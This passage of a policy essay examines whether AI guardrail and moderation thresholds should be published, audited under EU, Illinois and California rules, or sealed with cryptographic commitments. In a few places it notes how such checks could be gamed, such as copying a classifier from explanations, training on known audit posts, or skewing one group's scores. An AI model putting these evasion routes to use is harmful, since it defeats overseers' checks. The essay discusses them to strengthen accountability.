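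Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low but not negligible", partly because it thought similar undiscovered gaps had become more likely. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) agreed that this was the right thing to worry about and praised the company for voluntarily disclosing alarming facts. Even if Anthropic had routinely published a table of thresholds or error rates, someone would still have had to discover this failure and describe it.

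### What a threshold can show sooner

Error rates take time to measure, especially for a small group. To estimate a false positive rate of about 8% to within one percentage point, reviewers need roughly 2,800 harmless posts. Misses are much harder to measure, because reviewers have to look for them among posts that nobody flagged. Estimating a miss rate of about 20% to within four points takes nearly 400 harmful posts. If one post in 1,000 is harmful, reviewers choosing posts at random would have to read almost 400,000 to find that many.

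Meta's experience shows how long this can take. The Business for Social Responsibility review found that Meta had removed too much harmless content in Arabic in May 2021. Meta responded to the review's recommendations in September 2022, 16 months after those events. By contrast, the public learned about the lower thresholds of October 2023 within two weeks, but only because the Wall Street Journal obtained them.

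In its final update on the review, Meta (2025) said it had fully implemented 16 of the 21 recommendations, including some that it had agreed to follow only in part. In November 2024, it launched a system that sends Arabic posts to the moderators most likely to understand the dialect. Meta expects this to reduce mistakes, but the update gives no error rates for Arabic before or after the change, so readers can't tell whether it did.

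Meta also decided not to track how much hateful content on its services targets particular groups, such as Jews or Muslims, saying it lacked the resources. Those figures would have helped show which groups its moderation was failing to protect. A company that says it lacks the resources to measure errors in ordinary times is unlikely to measure them in the first weeks of a war.

If an operator lowers its threshold from 80% to 25% without changing the classifier, the public can see immediately that it has decided to accept more wrongful removals, even if nobody yet knows how many more. Supporters of publication can therefore agree that a single threshold means little and still want a dated record of changes. To be useful, the record would also have to include the date of any change of classifier, because a lower threshold on a new classifier's scale might be more lenient.

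An operator that instead reports changes in the number of flags, as Harbour Chat does, could report just as quickly. It could run the new setting on the previous day's traffic and count the additional flags in minutes, without waiting for human reviewers. But the count wouldn't show how many of those flags were mistakes.

### Setting a minimum performance

A regulator could also leave the threshold to the operator and set public limits on errors. In the chatbot example, a rule might require guardrails to catch at least 90% of harmful conversations and block at most 2% of harmless ones. The threshold of 0.5 would pass because it catches 95% and blocks 1%, while the threshold of 0.9 would fail because it catches only 80%. The operator could replace its classifier and choose any new threshold, as long as the new combination passed the same test.

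The limits would establish publicly how many errors are acceptable, which is much of what supporters of publishing thresholds want, but they might be too loose. Even a limit of 2%, which sounds strict, would allow the chatbot to block 19,980 harmless conversations in every million, twice as many as it blocked at a threshold of 0.5. The rule would also give operators no reason to reduce errors below the limit, even if they could easily do so.

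A limit on the average error rate would also miss unequal treatment. If the two-language platform had to keep wrongful flags below 3%, it would pass with an average of 2.6%, even though people writing in the second language faced a rate of 8%. The regulator would have to apply the limit to each group and test enough posts from each to measure its rate reliably. It would also need new posts for each test, because an operator that knew the old ones could train its classifier to pass them.

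## Whether outsiders can check a withheld threshold

The middle course works only if someone outside the company can see the thresholds withheld from the public. Harbour Chat's hypothetical notice let a regulator inspect every threshold and score. Real arrangements in the EU and the United States provide less access. None specifically requires companies to show outsiders their guardrail thresholds, although several give outsiders enough access to ask for them.

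| Arrangement | Who sees the company's material | Who pays | What the public gets | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU platform audits | A private auditor | The platform | The report, minus confidential parts | A fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
| EU researcher access | Researchers approved by a national regulator | The researchers' funders | The research results | The same fine |
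| Illinois audits, from 2028 | A private auditor | The developer | A summary and a redacted report | A penalty of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| California's register of auditors | Whoever the company hires | The company | Nothing | No penalty |
| White House accord | An external auditor | The company | No promise to publish | No legal penalty |

### Large platforms in the EU

The first two arrangements come from the Digital Services Act and apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 37, these companies must hire an independent auditor at least once a year and give it access to all relevant data and premises. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the act, including the duty to enforce its own rules diligently, objectively and with regard for users' rights. An auditor therefore has good reason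 to ask whether a platform uses different thresholds for different groups.

The platform can remove confidential information from the report it publishes, but it must send the complete report to the European Commission and its national regulator and explain the cuts. Officials can then see what the public can't and challenge weak reasons for withholding it.

Article 40 lets those officials demand an explanation of how a platform's algorithms work and how the company tested them. It also lets approved researchers request data to study systemic risks in the EU, including threats to freedom of expression. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and publish their results free of charge. A platform that thinks a request would expose trade secrets or seriously weaken its security has 15 days to ask the regulator to change it, and must suggest another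 way to meet the researchers' needs. It might offer error rates for each group instead of the thresholds, and the regulator would decide whether that was enough.

Researchers can use this right only to study risks in the EU, so it would have been poorly suited to investigating the 25% threshold that Meta reportedly applied in the Palestinian territories. They would have had to show that hiding comments there also affected people in Europe, perhaps by depriving them of news about the war.

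### State laws on AI developers

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of the companies that develop the most advanced AI models, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies the requirement to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks. From 2028, each must also pay an auditor to check every year that it has followed its framework.

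The thresholds in the Illinois law are levels of dangerous ability in a model, and the law doesn't mention guardrail classifiers. But a developer's framework must also describe its safeguards, and the auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit. If a developer wrote that its weapons filter would catch at least 95% of a set of test requests, the auditor could ask for the test results and the threshold behind them. The auditor would have little reason to ask if the framework said only that the company uses appropriate filters. In either case, the auditor couldn't get the threshold for insults, because the law covers only risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

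The developer can require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises without copying it or taking notes. This protects a secret threshold well, but an auditor without notes may struggle to compare hundreds of thresholds with last year's. The developer can't make the auditor's payment depend on the result, and neither company may have a financial interest in the other.

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. As under California's SB 53, it must describe and justify its redactions as far as secrecy allows. State officials, unlike their European counterparts, are entitled only to the redacted copy, so those who might dispute a redaction normally can't see what the developer chose to remove.

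The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2% of the smallest revenue that brings a developer under the audit requirement. A company that wanted to keep an auditor out could afford that, though a public lawsuit by the state's Attorney General might do more damage than the penalty. Two other provisions may be more useful. One bars a large developer from making materially false statements about how it follows its framework, unless it made them reasonably and in good faith. The other bars it from punishing safety staff who report violations to the state. If a company loosened its weapons filter but told the public it had not, an employee who knew could therefore report it without waiting for the annual audit.

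California has regulated AI auditors without requiring any company to have an audit. Under the law set out in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. After that, only registered auditors may audit the controls that companies need to comply with state law. The law doesn't give auditors a right to see anything. If a company withholds its thresholds, the auditor must record the gap in its report to the company, which doesn't have to publish the report.

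The register could still make audits under other laws more trustworthy. Auditors may not assess their own work or assign anyone to an audit who held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months. An earlier version of the bill would also have banned auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final version bans individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit, so someone who hopes to be hired soon afterward would have a reason to be lenient. CIO Dive reported that Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill together with SB 813, which covers outside organizations that assess whether AI systems comply with state law.

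### Promises by the companies

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes their promise to have an external auditor or evaluator assess whether the companies' controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". The auditor reports to a committee of the company's board.

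An auditor who checks whether detection works as intended would probably need to know the intended threshold. This check would also cover failures like the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biological weapons screening. But the auditor would be judging the system by what the company intended. If a company chose to hide one group's comments at 25% certainty and its software did so, the auditor could truthfully report that it was working as intended.

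Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government doesn't appoint the auditor and that the accord doesn't prescribe a testing method. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it also creates no new legal requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies later agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, so a company could hire its auditor a month before those standards are in place.

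Anthropic and OpenAI also pledged in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. An embedded evaluator could see a threshold change on the day it happened, while an annual auditor might have learned of Meta's October 2023 changes most of a year later. But evaluators who work beside a company's staff every day may become reluctant to criticize them, and a company can withdraw a voluntary pledge. The public would benefit most if evaluators could publish their conclusions without the company's approval.

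### When a company tells a court that its rule is secret

People who challenge an automated decision often hear that the explanation is a trade secret. The EU's highest court ruled on that defence in February 2025. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month phone contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, had automatically rated the customer as a poor risk. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken EU data protection law by not giving the customer meaningful information about the logic of the decision. When the customer tried to enforce that judgment, another court asked the EU court what exactly the company had to disclose.

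*Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the ruling, states that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand it. If the company thinks the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. That body weighs the customer's interests against the company's and decides how much the customer may see. National law may not give trade secrets automatic priority.

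This takes the decision about secrecy away from the company, as Cofone and Strandburg recommend. A judge who examined a guardrail's threshold could disclose it to the user, withhold it, or reveal only that the score was close to it. Helbing, in *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, reads the ruling as favouring data protection in principle without creating a general duty to disclose algorithms.

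The right covers only guardrail decisions that software makes about a person using personal data and that have legal or similarly serious effects. A chatbot's refusal to answer one medical question probably doesn't qualify, but a blocked benefits claim or a permanent ban from a platform where someone earns a living might.

The Court also suggested that a company could tell people how far different data would have changed the result. For credit, it might tell a customer that they would have passed with a slightly higher income, which is hard to fake. For a guardrail, it would tell users which changes to a message would have let it through. In Gaikwad's experiments, such explanations helped adversaries copy a classifier with far fewer queries. A company could reasonably ask a court to consider that risk, and the court might order a full explanation for a blocked insult but a vaguer one for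 a blocked question about weapons.

Users have to be persistent to get this far. The phone customer had already won once and had to go back to court to give that win any practical effect. Few people would do that over a hidden comment. One ruling can still help others if it establishes what the company must tell everyone in the same position.

### Sealing the threshold

Auditors and judges have to trust the records a company shows them. Kroll, Huey and colleagues proposed cryptographic commitments in 2017 partly to reduce the need for that trust. A commitment works like a sealed envelope that the company hands over before anyone knows there will be a dispute. For a threshold τ of 0.70, the steps are:

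1. The operator chooses a long random number, r, and keeps it secret.
2. It puts τ and r through a hash function, H, a public formula that turns any input into a string of fixed length. The result is c = H(τ, r).
3. It publishes c with the date.
4. Later, it shows τ and r to an auditor, a court or the public. They put the two numbers through the same formula and check that the result matches c.

The operator can't claim afterwards that the threshold was 0.80, because nobody knows a practical way to find a second pair of numbers that produces the same string. The random number, r, keeps the threshold secret. If the formula didn't include r, anyone could put the thousand or so possible thresholds through it and see which one matched.

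The operator has to seal its classifier in the same way. Otherwise it could leave the threshold at 0.70 and add 0.10 to the scores of one group's messages, which would have the same effect as lowering that group's threshold to 0.60.

Opening the envelope reveals the threshold, but the operator can also prove that it followed the threshold while the envelope stays closed. A zero-knowledge proof is a piece of data that convinces other people that a statement is true without telling them anything else. For a blocked message x, the statement would be:

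the sealed classifier gives x a score of at least the sealed threshold

The user can check the proof against the published strings without learning the score or the threshold. An adversary learns nothing new about the threshold, because the block already showed that the score had reached it.

These proofs take a lot of computing. Sun, Li and Zhang reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that they could prove the output of a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. At 15 minutes each, one machine could produce 96 proofs a day, so a service that screened a million messages a day would need more than 10,000 machines to prove every decision. Faster methods or smaller classifiers would reduce that number.

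The operator could instead supply proofs only when users ask for them. If it flagged 0.8% of a million messages a day and 1% of the senders asked for a proof, it would need 80 proofs a day, which one machine could produce. An auditor could also check decisions picked at random. If the operator broke its own rule in 1% of cases, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The operator would have to seal its complete list of decisions before the auditor chose the sample, or it could leave out decisions that broke the rule. An auditor who is allowed to see the threshold can open the sealed value directly and doesn't need zero-knowledge proofs.

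### What a sealed threshold can't show

If Meta had sealed one threshold for everyone in October 2023 and proved each decision against it, it could not have secretly applied a stricter one in the Palestinian territories. It would have had to publish a second string, and people would have asked why. People could also have seen when Meta changed the threshold, because it would have had to replace the string. With a further proof, Meta could have shown whether the new threshold was lower than the old one without revealing either.

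These methods would not have shown whether the thresholds were fair. An operator can seal a threshold of 0.25 as easily as one of 0.80, and can prove that it followed the rule in every case even if most of the comments it hid were harmless. As Kim objected, such tools can't guarantee an unbiased system. If the classifier mistakes religious phrases for threats, the proofs will show only that it did so consistently, so outsiders still need error rates for each group to detect the bias.

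Proofs on request would also miss traffic that never reached the classifier. When Anthropic's filters were off for its contractors, the threshold could have stayed sealed and unchanged. Nobody would have requested a proof, because the filters blocked none of the contractors' messages. An auditor would have found the gap only by asking for proof that the classifier had screened a sample of the messages that got through.

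### Publishing old thresholds

An operator could avoid most of this mathematics by publishing each threshold after retiring it. Someone whose comment disappeared last year could then learn what threshold had applied. Researchers could see which groups faced stricter settings and compare the changes with the news at the time. If the operator had published a sealed string when it adopted the threshold, readers could also check that it had not altered the value since.

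An old threshold is least useful to adversaries when the operator has also replaced the classifier, because the new classifier's scores have a different meaning. If the operator keeps the classifier and only moves the threshold from 0.70 to 0.68, publishing the old value reveals nearly everything about the new one. It would therefore be sensible for operators to publish a classifier's thresholds when they retire that classifier.

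If operators have to publish a threshold only after retiring it, they could keep an embarrassing one secret by never retiring it. Meta's temporary threshold for graphic content was still in force after about two months. A deadline would help, such as requiring operators to publish each threshold one year after adopting it, even if it is still in use. A regulator could grant extensions for weapons filters and refuse them for insult filters.

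Publishing a threshold after a year is too late to help someone reporting from a war, whose video may have been most valuable in the first few hours, but it lets the public debate the operator's conduct before the next war. A threshold for weapons may need protection for as long as the classifier is in use. If a platform lowered its threshold for comments for three weeks and then restored it, the temporary value needs very little protection. The operator should publish only that value, because the normal one is back in use.

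### Experts and the public

Supporters of publication can accept that all these checks work and still object that they leave the wrong people in charge. An auditor can find out whether a company followed its rule, but a 25% threshold rests on the judgement that hiding three harmless comments is as bad as missing one hateful one. That judgement isn't technical, and an accountant or computer scientist has no better claim to make it than a resident of Ramallah. The public also didn't choose the auditor and can't remove one who is too lenient.

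Cofone and Strandburg recognize that the auditors, agencies and representatives who watch the operator on the public's behalf have interests of their own, so society may need someone to watch them too. For example, an auditor paid by the operator may want to be hired again. Cofone and Strandburg therefore advise paying attention to how auditors are funded, and think expert agencies are best suited to overseeing private companies. Auditors may also need expertise in both data science and the subject of the decisions. An auditor who understands classifiers but not Palestinian Arabic could miss the most important errors.

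Supporters of the middle course reply that auditors can publish their findings without revealing the threshold values. An auditor might report that a platform had lowered its threshold for one group further than for any other, that wrongful removals in that group had roughly tripled, and that the company had no written reason for the difference. Readers could then demand an explanation from the company without knowing that the threshold was 25%. The Oversight Board did some of this in its Al-Shifa decision when it disclosed that Meta had lowered a threshold.

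The strength of that reply depends on who redacts the findings. In Illinois the developer makes the redactions and state officials normally see only the redacted version, so a developer could remove an uncomfortable finding by calling it a trade secret. In the EU, the regulator gets the complete report and can object. A rule that let companies redact numbers but not conclusions would keep a threshold just as secret and give the public more information to challenge.

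Under Cofone and Strandburg's proposal for staged disclosure, an unexplained tripling of wrongful removals could lead to publication of the threshold, which gives the company a reason to avoid such findings. They also suggest showing secret material to trusted representatives, such as unions or public interest organizations, who might owe a legal duty of loyalty to the people they represent. An organization acting for Palestinian users could see the threshold in confidence, hear Meta's reasons and say publicly whether it found them convincing, though its members would still have to trust its account of what it had seen.
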